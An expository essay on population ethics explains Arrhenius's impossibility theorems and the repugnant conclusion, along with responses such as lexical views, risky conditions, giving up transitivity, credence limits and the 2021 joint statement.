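Suppose that in Non-Elitism one beneficiary is always enough. One person at 100 and one at 1 can then both move to 99. Those two and two more people at 1 can then all move to 98. After 98 rounds there are 2^98 people, about 3 × 10^29, all at level 2. The theorem only requires this number to be finite. So for any number of people at 100, if enough others are at 1, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2. Call this levelling.

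Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly gives a similar result. No matter how many people fall from 3 to some negative level, raising enough others from 3 to 100 makes up for it. We will call this compensation.

Now suppose that Weak Non-Sadism holds for ten lives at −100, and that raising a million people from 3 to 100 compensates for ten people falling from 3 to −100. Start with 1,000,010 people at 3 and add 500 people at 100.

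1. Lower ten of the original people to −100 and raise the other million to 100. By compensation, the result is at least as good.
2. Replace the ten people at −100 with a vast number of people at 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, this is at least as good again.
3. There are now 1,000,500 people at 100 and a vast number at 1. By levelling, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2.
4. By Egalitarian Dominance, it is better for everyone to be at 3.

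Adding enough people at 3 to the original 1,000,010 is therefore better than adding 500 people at 100. The same holds if we replace 500 with any other number, and we can make the number of people at 3 as large as we like.

This doesn't yet contradict Weak Quality Addition, which also involves terrible lives. Suppose that condition holds for 20 lives at −50, and that raising two million people from 3 to 100 compensates for lowering 20 people from 3 to −50. Let Q be the original population plus two million people at 100. By the first part of the proof, however many more people at 100 we add to Q, the original population plus enough people at 3 is better. We can then lower 20 of the added people at 3 to −50 and raise two million others to 100. By compensation, the result is at least as good, and it consists of Q, 20 people at −50 and a vast number at 3. So however many excellent lives we add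 to Q, adding the 20 terrible lives and enough barely good ones is better, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

### The order of "every" and "some"

The proof constructs Q after we know that the condition holds for 20 lives at −50. In Arrhenius's original wording, the condition begins "for any population", so the number of terrible lives can depend on the population. It might be 20 for one population and 30 for Q. Compensating for 30 terrible lives would require more people at 100, which would change the population and might change the number again.

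Thomas noticed this gap. The table gives the corrected condition, in which one number of terrible lives works for every population. His correction shows that Arrhenius's argument fails to establish a clash between the original conditions, but it doesn't prove that they are consistent. The difference matters little morally. Thomas finds the corrected conclusion almost as repugnant as the original, and admits that it isn't easy to understand how they differ.

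### Can slight losses add up to a terrible life?

Arrhenius considered whether the theorem depends on the structure of well-being. He assumes that there are only finitely many levels of well-being between any two. If there were always another level in between, he argues, we could pick a finite set of levels as close together as we liked and prove the theorem for those.

But this reply assumes that finitely many slight losses lead from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thornley calls this assumption Finite Fine-Grainedness in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, and credits Thomas and Erik Carlson with pointing out that the theorems depend on it. Levelling and compensation both use it, because they repeat a slight loss until the total loss is enormous.

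An example by the philosopher Roger Crisp suggests why someone might deny it. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same slight amount. Yet many people think no number of extra days would make it as good as Haydn's.

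Lexical views allow this judgement. The simplest, Lexical Totalism, gives each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy, love and meaning, and one for lower goods such as pleasure. Haydn's life might be (5, 0) and a long oyster life (0, 1,000,000). The view compares higher goods first and uses lower goods only to break ties. It ranks populations the same way, by total higher goods and then by total lower goods.

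On this view, two lives differ slightly only if they have the same amount of higher goods. Slight losses can reduce (5, 10) to (5, 9) but never to (0, 2), so levelling fails. All five conditions still hold in their plain-words form. Weak Quality Addition, for instance, holds because excellent lives add higher goods, terrible lives subtract them, and barely good lives leave the amount unchanged.

The tiered rules of Rusonik and colleagues have a similar structure, but a lexical totalist would say a loss can't be slight if it moves someone into a lower tier.

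### What happens to the other five theorems

Lexical Totalism is a counterexample to four of Arrhenius's theorems if we read their conditions as about slight losses. The table leaves out Egalitarian Dominance, which all six theorems use. "Repugnant addition" means that, for some background population, adding enough barely good lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones.

| Theorem | Other conditions | What follows | Lexical Totalism |
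|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quantity | Repugnant conclusion | Refutes it |
| Second | Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion | Repugnant conclusion | Violates Inequality Aversion |
| Third | Inequality Aversion, Non-Sadism, Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant addition | Violates Inequality Aversion |
| Fourth | General Non-Extreme Priority, Non-Elitism, Weak Non-Sadism | Repugnant addition | Refutes it |
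| Fifth | Dominance Addition, General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very repugnant conclusion | Refutes it |
| Sixth | The same as the fourth | Repugnant addition, with terrible lives included | Refutes it |

Under Quantity, adding enough people makes up for a slight loss to everyone in a population. The first theorem applies this repeatedly to get from 100 down to 2, so it also assumes that a series of slight losses can lead from one to the other.

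The proof of the second theorem is valid whatever the structure of well-being. Suppose there are ten people at 100. By Dominance Addition, it is at least as good to raise them to 101 and add any number of people at 1. Inequality Aversion is an axiom that allows levelling between any three levels, so if we add enough people at 1, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, it is better still for everyone to be at 3.

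A lexical totalist can still reject Inequality Aversion. Thornley points out that the axiom would allow us to reduce Haydn's life to that of a hundred-year-old oyster, as long as enough other oysters lived to 100 instead of 99. Arrhenius defends the axiom by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but the derivation relies on slight steps between welfare levels, which Finite Fine-Grainedness guarantees. Denying Finite Fine-Grainedness therefore leaves the second and third theorems valid but makes Inequality Aversion, one of their axioms, less plausible.

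### Is there a gap between good lives?

One objection is that autonomy, love and meaning all come in degrees. If a tiny loss of autonomy makes a life only slightly worse, many such losses would lead from Haydn's life to the oyster's.

Thornley lists several replies. John Stuart Mill thought that higher pleasures depend on different faculties from lower ones, so no series of small steps connects them. Jacob Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, not how meaningful it is. James Griffin and Carlson suggest that an excellent life may need several goods together, so that losing one of them makes the life much worse.

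These replies show that there could be a gap, but they don't show where it is. Baker (2025), in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Theravāda Buddhists would deny Finite Fine-Grainedness because of the special value of awakening. He concludes that any plausible denial needs a good with "rather esoteric axiological properties", meaning that it is valuable in a very unusual way. Few ordinary accounts of well-being include such a good.

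Lexical views also face a dilemma, which Thornley describes in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. Either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or the ranking leaves a great many populations unranked. However, he argues that Archimedean views, on which quantity can always make up for quality, face an analogous dilemma. The dilemma for lexical views therefore gives us little reason to prefer Archimedean ones.

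### Adding risk

Even if no slight loss can turn Haydn's life into an oyster's, the risk of getting the oyster's life instead can increase slightly. Thornley uses this to prove the impossibility without assuming Finite Fine-Grainedness.

He replaces Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority with risky versions. Under Risky Non-Elitism, some fixed increase in one person's risk of falling to the next level down is acceptable, whatever that risk already is, if enough worse-off people rise to that level. There may now be a gap between the two levels. Risky General Non-Extreme Priority changes the other condition in the same way.

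The increase can be as small as 10^−100. To show how small this is, Thornley imagines a coin with that chance of landing heads. If someone had tossed it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10^−73.

Suppose instead that the increase is one in a million and that 1,000 beneficiaries are enough to make up for it. After a million such increases, the person is certain to fall and a billion others have gained. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. The original conditions therefore hold even across a gap, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof works as before. Thornley rebuilds the other five theorems in the same way. In the second and third, Risky Non-Elitism implies Inequality Aversion, so defenders of lexical views can no longer reject Inequality Aversion while accepting Risky Non-Elitism.

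A natural way to extend Lexical Totalism to risk is to calculate the expected amount of each kind of good separately. A 10^−100 chance of losing 5 units of higher goods then reduces the expected amount of higher goods by 5 × 10^−100 units, and no amount of pleasure for other people can make up for it. This extended view therefore violates Risky Non-Elitism. Almost everything we do changes somebody's risk of losing autonomy or love by at least that much, so lower goods would almost never affect what we should do.

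A commenter on Thornley's forum post, *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect*, suggested that people with lexical views would reject the conditions involving risk. They can do so consistently, since the theorem proves only that they must reject something. But their view is harder to defend once risk is involved. It seems reasonable to decline to trade Haydn's life for oyster pleasures, but not to refuse pleasure, however great, to avoid a 10^−100 risk.

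Ignoring very small risks doesn't solve the problem. If an increase in risk of 10^−100 never matters, the risky conditions hold and the argument still works. If risks matter only above some threshold, the tiny increase that crosses it outweighs any amount of pleasure.

Thornley's theorem also has a background assumption, that we can rank risky prospects as well as certain outcomes. He defends this assumption by arguing that a theory without such rankings would be useless in practice. A minister deciding whether to make childcare cheaper, for example, can't know exactly who will be born under either policy. In the forum post, Thornley says he accepts total utilitarianism, including the very repugnant conclusion, because he considers every alternative worse.

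### Leaving some populations unranked

Neither Arrhenius nor Thomas assumes that the ranking is complete, so the clash remains even if some populations can't be compared. But most of the conditions require one population to be "at least as good" as another, which implies that the two are comparable. Someone who thinks that many populations can't be compared might accept only that the first is "not worse" than the second.

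If we replace "at least as good" with "not worse" in just one of Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition, the principles still clash. If we replace it in both, a ranking can satisfy all the principles. One that does ranks a population at least as high as another only if its total and average well-being are both at least as high.

- The first three conditions compare populations of the same size, where total and average well-being agree. Both rise when everyone is better off, and neither falls when one person loses 1 and someone else gains at least 1.
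- Adding lives worth living gives a higher total than adding bad ones, so it is never worse.
- Adding enough excellent lives brings the average close to 100. Terrible lives plus barely good ones can match the total only if there are so many barely good lives that the average is close to 3 or lower.

Avoiding the clash this way has a serious drawback. Suppose ten people each have a welfare level of 100. Adding one person at −100 gives a total of 900 and an average of about 82, while adding 100 people at 1 gives a total of 1,100 and an average of 10. Because the total and the average rank these options differently, the rule doesn't imply that adding the terrible life is worse.

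### Giving up transitivity

Transitivity is harder to do without, because each of these proofs links several comparisons. A simpler conflict, based on Parfit's mere addition paradox, shows what happens if we reject it.

| Population | People |
|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 |
| B | 10 at 101 and 1,000 at 1 |
| C | 1,010 at 2 |
| D | 1,010 at 3 |

In population A, ten people have excellent lives. B seems better than A, because those ten gain and the 1,000 people added have lives worth living. C has as many people as B and seems better, because everyone is equally well off and the average is slightly higher. But A seems better than C, since ten excellent lives seem better than 1,010 lives barely worth living. If "better than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply that C is better than A, which contradicts the third. Without transitivity, we can accept all three, as Larry Temkin and Stuart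 Rachels have suggested.

We then have to decide what to do when A, B and C are all available. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius points out that each is worse than one of the others. If an action is right only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative, all three choices are wrong. If we say instead that no choice is right or wrong in such cases, then it wouldn't be wrong to choose a fourth option that gave everyone a terrible life.

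Arrhenius also proves the impossibility without transitivity. He replaces it with Maximality, which requires every set of populations to include at least one that is not worse than any other. The cycle violates Maximality because each population in it is worse than another.

Another of his theorems concerns right and wrong actions and doesn't rank outcomes. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only options.

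1. Choosing C is wrong, because everyone in D is better off and both populations are equal and of the same size.
2. If choosing C is wrong, so is choosing B, which has more inequality and a lower average.
3. If choosing B is wrong, so is choosing A, which lacks B's extra lives and leaves the original ten people worse off.
4. If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D, where all the lives are barely worth living.

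Every option is therefore wrong. Arrhenius rejects this result because he thinks it must at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly.

The third step is open to doubt. In an example of Parfit's, a woman may either have a child with a mild disability or have no child. If she could instead have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability would be wrong. But having no child still seems permissible, so ruling out one way of adding a person needn't rule out adding nobody. Arrhenius accepts that his condition may not be sensitive enough to the other options available. He reports that two weaker conditions, modelled on Weak Non-Sadism and Non-Extreme Priority, can replace it.

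### Weakening transitivity by computer

We could also weaken transitivity instead of abandoning it. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) tested several weaker forms with the proof assistant Isabelle. They used Parfit's original version of the paradox, in which the first ten people stay at 100 in B. The three judgements are that A is better than C, C is better than B, and B is at least as good as A.

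The method ranks possible worlds and derives the ranking of populations from it. Population A is at least as good as population C if at least one of the best worlds containing either population contains A. A is better than C if, in addition, none of those worlds contains C. "Best" can mean that a world is at least as good as every alternative, or that no alternative is better. These definitions differ when some worlds are not ranked against each other.

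| Requirement on the ranking of worlds | Best = at least as good as every alternative | Best = no alternative is better |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Clash | Clash if there are finitely many worlds |
| Interval order | Clash | Clash |
| Quasi-transitivity | No clash | Clash if there are finitely many worlds |
| No cycles of "better" | No clash | No clash |

In an interval order, each world's value is a range instead of a single number, and one world is better than another only when its whole range lies above the other's. Ties then need not be transitive, but the clash remains. As in Arrow's setting, quasi-transitivity requires only "better than" to be transitive. Parent and Benzmüller write in their summary that quasi-transitivity avoids the paradox under either definition of "best", but their own results show that it doesn't do so under the second when the number of worlds is finite.

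The second definition also lets us keep full transitivity if there is an endless series of better and better worlds. Parent and Benzmüller find this solution questionable because their rule makes every action obligatory if there is no best world.

Banning only cycles works under both definitions. We can rank A above C and C above B, and say that A and B are equally good. This ranking has no cycle of "better", though it is strange for two populations to be equally good when a third is worse than one and better than the other.

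The escape relies on B being only "at least as good" as A. In Arrhenius's version, the first ten people rise to 101, so B is better than A. If each population corresponds to a single world, the three judgements then form a cycle, which violates even the weakest requirement in the table.

### A checklist for any impossibility theorem

1. Write down what the theorem ranks, which levels of well-being it allows, and whether the ranking must be complete and transitive.
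2. Next to each step of the proof, note the axioms and background assumptions it uses, and cross out any axiom that no step needs.
3. Check the order of "every" and "some". A number that may vary with the population is a weaker demand than one number for all populations.
4. If the proof repeats a small change, check that finitely many repetitions cover the whole distance and that every step really is small.
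5. Replace "at least as good" with "not worse" and look for an incomplete ranking that satisfies the result.
6. Replace transitivity with Maximality and see whether the clash returns.
7. If a view escapes the theorem, restate the axioms for risky prospects and test the view again.
8. Ask whether better information about well-being would help. It does for Arrow's theorem, but Arrhenius notes that his own holds even if we know everything about how well off people are.
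9. If dropping a background assumption leaves the proof valid, check whether the axioms are still plausible without it.

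## Deciding which axiom to give up

A proof that axioms are inconsistent shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. Sakamoto's six axioms for populations of different sizes become consistent if we drop any one of them, so consistency alone is no more reason to accept the repugnant conclusion than to accept the sadistic conclusion. Greaves describes choosing a theory of population ethics as choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

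Philosophers usually choose which axiom to give up by comparing general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revising whichever they trust less until the two fit together. They may also try to show that an intuition comes from a bias, or ask how confident they can be in each axiom once they know that the axioms conflict.

### How a clash limits our degrees of belief

Suppose we express our confidence in each axiom as a probability. If three axioms can't all be true, the probability that at least one is false is 1. That probability can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. If we give each axiom a probability of 0.9, that sum is only 0.3, so our degrees of belief are inconsistent.

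For k clashing axioms with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the same reasoning gives

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₖ) ≥ 1, so p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ k − 1.

If three axioms are jointly inconsistent, their probabilities can add up to at most 2, an average of 0.67. With six axioms the maximum is 5, so we can give each a probability of 0.83. An inconsistency among many axioms is therefore weaker evidence against any one of them than an inconsistency among a few.

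The limit applies separately to each minimal conflict. Hammond Equity conflicts with Strong Pareto and Continuity together, and with Minimal Aggregation alone. If our credence is 0.95 in Strong Pareto and 0.9 in Continuity, our credence in Hammond Equity can be at most 0.15. If we also have a credence of 0.95 in Minimal Aggregation, the limit falls to 0.05.

We can do the same with Sakamoto's six axioms if we take transitivity for granted. Suppose someone has these degrees of belief in five of them:

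| Axiom | Degree of belief |
|---|---|
| Minimal Increasing | 0.99 |
| Minimal Equity | 0.95 |
| No sadism | 0.90 |
| Extended Continuity | 0.85 |
| Compensation | 0.80 |

These add up to 4.49, so her degree of belief in No repugnance can be at most 0.51. But No repugnance and the first three axioms in the table also imply that some population is better than every group of two or more people in which anyone is even slightly below 0. If she is 98% sure that this is false, the limit drops to 0.18.

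Someone who starts out 95% sure of No repugnance can use the same calculation to lower their confidence in the other axioms instead. The limit rules out some combinations of beliefs, but we need other reasons to choose among the rest.

### Huemer's tests for an intuition

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, lists five questions that can help us decide whether to revise an intuition:

- Does it conflict with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared?
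- Can we plausibly explain it as the result of a bias or mistake?
- Is there more than one independent argument against it?
- Does it lack support from other intuitions and from any satisfactory theory?
- Is there a natural theoretical explanation for the opposite view?

Each "yes" is a reason to revise the intuition, though none is decisive. Huemer answers "yes" to all five questions for the intuition that the repugnant conclusion is false.

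Huemer's main argument is a version of the mere addition paradox. Its first step benefits the original people and adds others with lives barely worth living. He defends this step with what he calls Modal Pareto, the principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original people prefer the change because they gain, and the new people prefer it because they would rather exist than not.

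Huemer also defends transitivity. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, and that none of the four affects the value of the others. Having A and C together is then better than having B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D is also better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A.

The question about conflicting intuitions can't settle a minimal conflict by itself, because each axiom in the conflict is inconsistent with the others taken together. The question is more useful when the same axiom appears in many conflicts. Greaves points out that every existing impossibility theorem about populations assumes that the repugnant conclusion, or some close relative of it, is false. Total utilitarianism satisfies all the other axioms in these theorems, so anyone who can accept all of these conclusions can keep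 the rest.

This is a substantial advantage, but it partly reflects the field's history, since researchers after Parfit built their theorems around avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

### Explaining the intuition away

Huemer suggests several biases that could make the repugnant conclusion seem worse than it is. When we compare the two populations, we may imagine living in each and prefer the one where our own life would be better, and so ignore how many other people get to live. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a billion lives and a trillion lives feel much the same. And we may fail to see that many small benefits add up to a large one, or mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones.

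An explanation of this kind weakens an intuition by showing that we would probably have it even if it were false. Suppose we start out 50% confident that the repugnant conclusion is false, and that we would have a 90% chance of finding it unacceptable if it were false and a 30% chance if it were true. Finding it unacceptable should then raise our confidence that it is false to 75%. If biases raise the 30% to 80%, the same reaction should raise our confidence only to 53%.

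Our difficulty imagining large numbers doesn't fully explain the objection, however. Sakamoto notes that the problem arises even in small populations, since total utilitarianism ranks 101 people at welfare level 1 above ten people at level 10. People can object to that ranking without having to imagine a trillion lives. And if we distrust our intuitions about vast numbers, we should also be less sure of No sadism, which applies to additions of any size.

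### What surveys can show

Surveys could test these explanations. Researchers might ask one group to compare ten people at welfare level 10 with 101 people at level 1, and another to compare ten billion with 101 billion at the same levels. If both groups objected equally often, difficulty with large numbers would explain little. To test for self-interest, researchers could ask some respondents to imagine being randomly assigned a possible life, with some chance of never existing. They could also check whether people object less when the description stresses that everyone in the larger population is glad to be alive.

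The popularity of an intuition is harder to use as evidence. Knutsson (2024) discusses a remark by the philosopher Johann Frick that it would count seriously against an idea if it led to antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, because most people find antinatalism implausible. Knutsson replies that even if most people do, this is close to no argument at all. That reply is too strong if people reach their judgements independently and are more often right than wrong. But if they share the same bias, asking more people adds little evidence.

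Surveys of experts have a similar limitation. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) cites a survey in which most experts on discounting thought that the weight we give to the future should rest partly on objective moral premises. This is evidence about how experts think we should choose a discount rate, but it doesn't establish which moral premises are correct.

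### The statement by 29 researchers

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. The signatories included John Broome, Marc Fleurbaey and Yew-Kwang Ng. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agree on three points:

1. A theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion.
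2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement neither endorses nor rejects the repugnant conclusion, and leaves open whether avoiding it is desirable. Its signatories refuse to treat No repugnance as an axiom that every acceptable theory must satisfy, but they may still count a violation against a theory.

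They reach this position for different reasons, and some reject others' reasons. Some think the intuition is unreliable, for reasons like Huemer's. Others argue that the enormous population could never exist, and that a theory's advice in realistic cases matters more. A third group doubts that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before we have settled on a theory. On some views, the conclusion may also be acceptable if the two populations consist of different people and no one in the larger one could have a life that is more than barely worth living.

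Parfit became less sure of his method. Parfit (2016) still proposed a lexical view, on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of much less good ones. But Zuber and colleagues quote a 2017 paper in which he calls it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. They add that he might never have accepted their three points.

When Spears (2021) presented the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers objected that it offered little new argument and relied on its authors' authority. One asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent researchers wouldn't sign the opposite statement. Others defended it as a useful summary of arguments the field had neglected. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position, and that joint statements about method are common in other fields.

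The critics are right that 29 signatures from people who chose to sign don't show what the field as a whole believes. The statement is better evidence that researchers who disagree about the repugnant conclusion can agree not to require every theory to avoid it.

### Spears and Budolfson's argument

Spears and Budolfson, two of the signatories, make a stronger argument for the same position in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). They argue that avoiding the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose a theory, because every plausible theory implies some version of it.

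Formal definitions usually compare two whole populations with nobody in common. Spears and Budolfson object that real choices always leave some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died, so they allow both outcomes to contain the same background population. Their main theorem concerns complete and transitive rankings that satisfy Anonymity and Aggregation. Under Aggregation, a small group hardly matters once enough other people share a single level. More precisely, for any group, level and margin, adding enough people at that level makes the combined population better than an equally large one where everyone is that margin below the level, and worse than one where everyone is that margin above it.

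The theorem also needs an assumption about the zero point. It is enough to assume that a population with everyone at the same positive level is better than one with everyone at the same negative level, whatever the sizes of the two populations. The following example shows why such a ranking can favour adding ten people at −100 and many at 1 over adding ten people at 100.

1. Let the background population consist of many people at −1. If there are enough of them, adding ten people at 100 still leaves a population that is worse than one of the same size with everyone at −0.5.
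2. Now add ten people at −100 and a large number at 1 instead. If there are enough people at 1, the result is better than a population of the same size with everyone at 0.5.
3. Everyone at 0.5 is better than everyone at −0.5, so by transitivity it is better to add the terrible lives and the barely good ones.

Under average utilitarianism, 3,000 background people and 12,000 people at welfare level 1 are enough to make the alternative better than adding the excellent lives. Adding the excellent lives gives an average of about −0.66, while the alternative gives about 0.53. The theorem also covers total utilitarianism, variable-value rules and the usual prioritarian versions of these theories.

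In some cases average utilitarianism gives the repugnant verdict and total utilitarianism doesn't. Suppose ten people have welfare −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. Total welfare would be −10 with the first option and −99.99 with the second, so total utilitarianism favours adding the ten good lives. The averages would be −0.5 and about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living.

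This theorem does not apply to critical-level utilitarianism, maximin or rank-dependent rules such as the geometric Gini rule. To include them, Spears and Budolfson allow the tiny benefits to go to people who already exist. Under critical-level utilitarianism, creating ten people at −100 instead of ten at 100 lowers the score by 2,000. Giving three million existing people 0.001 each raises it by 3,000, so the rule ranks creating the terrible lives higher if this is the only way to provide those benefits. Under maximin, a gain of 0.001 for a single worst-off person at −200 would be enough.

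In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson combine two leading variable-value views with plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well off they are. They find that if adding good lives counts as an improvement in even a very narrow range of cases, both views become almost the same as total utilitarianism in practice.

### Are all the versions equally repugnant?

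Spears and Budolfson's conclusion depends on the moral premise that if implying the ordinary repugnant conclusion is enough to rule out a theory, so is implying a version with unaffected people. An average utilitarian can deny this. In the example with 3,000 people at −1, she might say that the added lives turn a mostly miserable world into a mostly good one, which makes the choice less repugnant. Spears and Budolfson answer that the unaffected people are irrelevant because nothing we do changes their lives. That answer convinces anyone who accepts independence, but average utilitarians already reject independence.

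Theories can differ in how repugnant they are even if each has some repugnant implication. Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion for every population of excellent lives, with or without a background population, whereas average utilitarianism implies it only with particular background populations. We could prefer the theory whose bad implications are rarer or less severe. But the case with ten people at −10 shows that average utilitarianism is not always the safer choice.

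The version with benefits for existing people is further from Parfit's original worry. The objection to it is mainly that many small gains, or one tiny gain for the worst off, can outweigh a great harm, and both problems already arise in a fixed population. Spears and Budolfson think this supports their view, since it means the repugnance isn't specific to population ethics. But someone who objects specifically to replacing excellent lives with a larger number of poor ones may reasonably treat the two cases differently.

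Sakamoto cites the joint statement and says he is examining only whether theories can avoid the repugnant conclusion, not whether they should. His definition leaves out unaffected people, and his capped rule avoids the conclusion only when nobody is at or below 0. This supports Spears and Budolfson's claim that such results depend heavily on which cases the definition includes.

### Giving up a different axiom

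Knutsson rejects another assumption that most of Arrhenius's theorems share, which is that large enough gains for people who already have good lives can make up for someone else's life being bad. He considers such trade-offs immoral, so he doesn't see the theorems as a problem for his view. He thinks there is no such thing as positive welfare, that adding people never makes an outcome better in itself, and that the best population is an empty one. He also praises a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain.

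This position is consistent, so accepting the repugnant conclusion isn't the only option, but few people will find this one easier to accept. If we measure misery by adding up how far people are below 0, a world with a billion flourishing people and one person at −0.001 is worse than a world with nobody. The rule also leads to a version of Spears and Budolfson's result. Creating ten people at −100 adds 1,000 units of misery, but raising two million people from −1 to −0.999 removes 2,000, so the rule favours doing both over doing neither.

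According to Kuruc and colleagues, those who do accept such trade-offs must accept the repugnant conclusion, allow that adding good lives sometimes makes things worse, accept a preference for inequality, or give up the idea of an impartial ranking. They reject the last option because without such a ranking we could not say that a tiny sacrifice by one person is worth making for enormous benefits to everyone else. They recommend revising familiar intuitions instead.

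We can sometimes postpone the decision. Kuruc and colleagues suggest evaluating a policy under both total and average utilitarianism, and report that the two evaluations often lead to the same recommendation. They cite the economist Angus Deaton's estimate that China's Great Leap Forward caused about 35 million deaths and prevented perhaps 40 million births. Whether the missing births were a further loss depends on the theory, but we can condemn the policies responsible without settling that question.

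### Why counting axioms doesn't work

Counting how many of Sakamoto's six axioms each theory satisfies does not help us choose among the six witnesses. Each of them, including the rule that ranks all populations as equally good, satisfies exactly five.

The score also depends on how we write the list. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that Pareto Efficiency implies Unanimity, the requirement to elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first, so a voting rule that satisfies Pareto Efficiency would get two points for partly the same property. Utilitarianism satisfies three of Strong Pareto, Continuity, Hammond Equity and Minimal Aggregation, and leximin satisfies two. If we add both versions of Pigou-Dalton, each theory satisfies four. If we also add a version of Hammond Equity that applies only below a poverty line, leximin leads five to four, although we have learned nothing new about either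 theory.

Weighting the axioms by how many rules they exclude wouldn't help, since that number doesn't measure moral importance. We could weight them by importance instead, but then we would have to make the moral judgements that the score was meant to replace.

### Switching between axioms case by case

Keeping all the clashing axioms and setting aside a different one in each case can produce a cycle, even if the theories being combined are each transitive. Suppose we use total well-being when nobody's level differs by more than 10 between two outcomes, and leximin otherwise. Total well-being ranks (2, 30) above (3, 22), and (3, 22) above (4, 14). But Bob's level differs by 16 between (2, 30) and (4, 14), so we use leximin, which ranks (4, 14) above (2, 30) and completes the cycle.

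In *Axiomatic Choice*, Ben Abramowitz and Nicholas Mattei describe a related problem that arises when people care about how we reach a decision as well as what we decide. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize. Sometimes Ann needs it more, and sometimes Bob does. Three judges each accept different decisions:

- Dee accepts any decision that gives the prize to whoever needs it more.
- Eve accepts only decisions made by the rule "always Ann".
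- Flo accepts only decisions made by the rule "always Bob".

If we try to satisfy as many judges as possible each time, we will use "always Ann" when Ann needs the prize more, which seems to satisfy Dee and Eve. When Bob needs it more, we will use "always Bob", which seems to satisfy Dee and Flo. But switching between the rules this way means following a third rule, which is to give the prize to whoever needs it more. Eve and Flo both reject that rule, so each decision satisfies only Dee. Using "always Ann" every time would do better, since it would always satisfy Eve, and also Dee whenever Ann needed the prize more.

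Even a single axiom can cause this problem. Suppose an axiom permits only two kinds of decision: giving Ann the prize by the rule "always Ann" when she needs it more, and giving Bob the prize by the rule "always Bob" when he does. The axiom determines the winner in every case. But if we choose winners this way, we are again following the third rule, and the axiom forbids every decision made by that rule. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, because the decisions we make using the axiom violate it when we judge them by it.

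An axiom that determines the outcome in every case provably avoids the paradox if it depends only on the case and the outcome, or only on the rule. Combining several axioms about rules can bring the paradox back, because switching between them may produce a rule that satisfies none of them. A theory that resolves clashes between axioms case by case therefore needs to be checked as a single rule.

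### How seriously to take the theorems

Endriss and Schmidtlein report two contrasting attitudes to impossibility theorems. In 1976 Charles Plott wrote that when such theorems show that our demands are inconsistent, "our philosophical positions must be altered accordingly". In 2003 Philippe Mongin warned against reading too much into technical results.

Plott is right that we can't keep accepting every axiom in a set that has been proven inconsistent. Mongin's warning applies to what we infer from such a proof. Many researchers took earlier theorems to show that a theory could avoid the repugnant conclusion if we accepted serious enough drawbacks elsewhere. Spears and Budolfson found that this reading depended on a definition that left out unaffected people. The theorems were correct, but whether cases that include unaffected people are just as repugnant is a moral question that we can't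 settle by proof.

Bryan Caplan, in *Social Choice Theory: A Case of Moral Blindness*, makes the more basic objection that the field tries to rank options without asking what they are. He imagines a group with three options: murder everyone outside the group, murder only the outsiders over six feet tall, or murder nobody. Every member most prefers the first. A rule that respects unanimous preferences would therefore select it, although murdering nobody is obviously right.

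Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok replies that we should first remove the morally unacceptable options and then use social choice theory to decide among the rest. Caplan does not object, but thinks this leaves the important moral work to other philosophers.

The murder example is a good objection to letting a group's votes settle what is right. It has less force against the axioms for ranking welfare profiles, because those profiles include the victims' welfare. Strong Pareto doesn't rank the murders as an improvement, since they make the victims much worse off. But a similar objection applies to broken promises and violated rights, which don't count under a welfarist rule unless they affect someone's well-being.

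Caplan also argues that the theorems are a waste of effort if they only show which axioms are consistent with each other. But his example is a moral argument against an axiom, and someone who accepts it still has to find out which principles can replace that axiom without causing a new contradiction.
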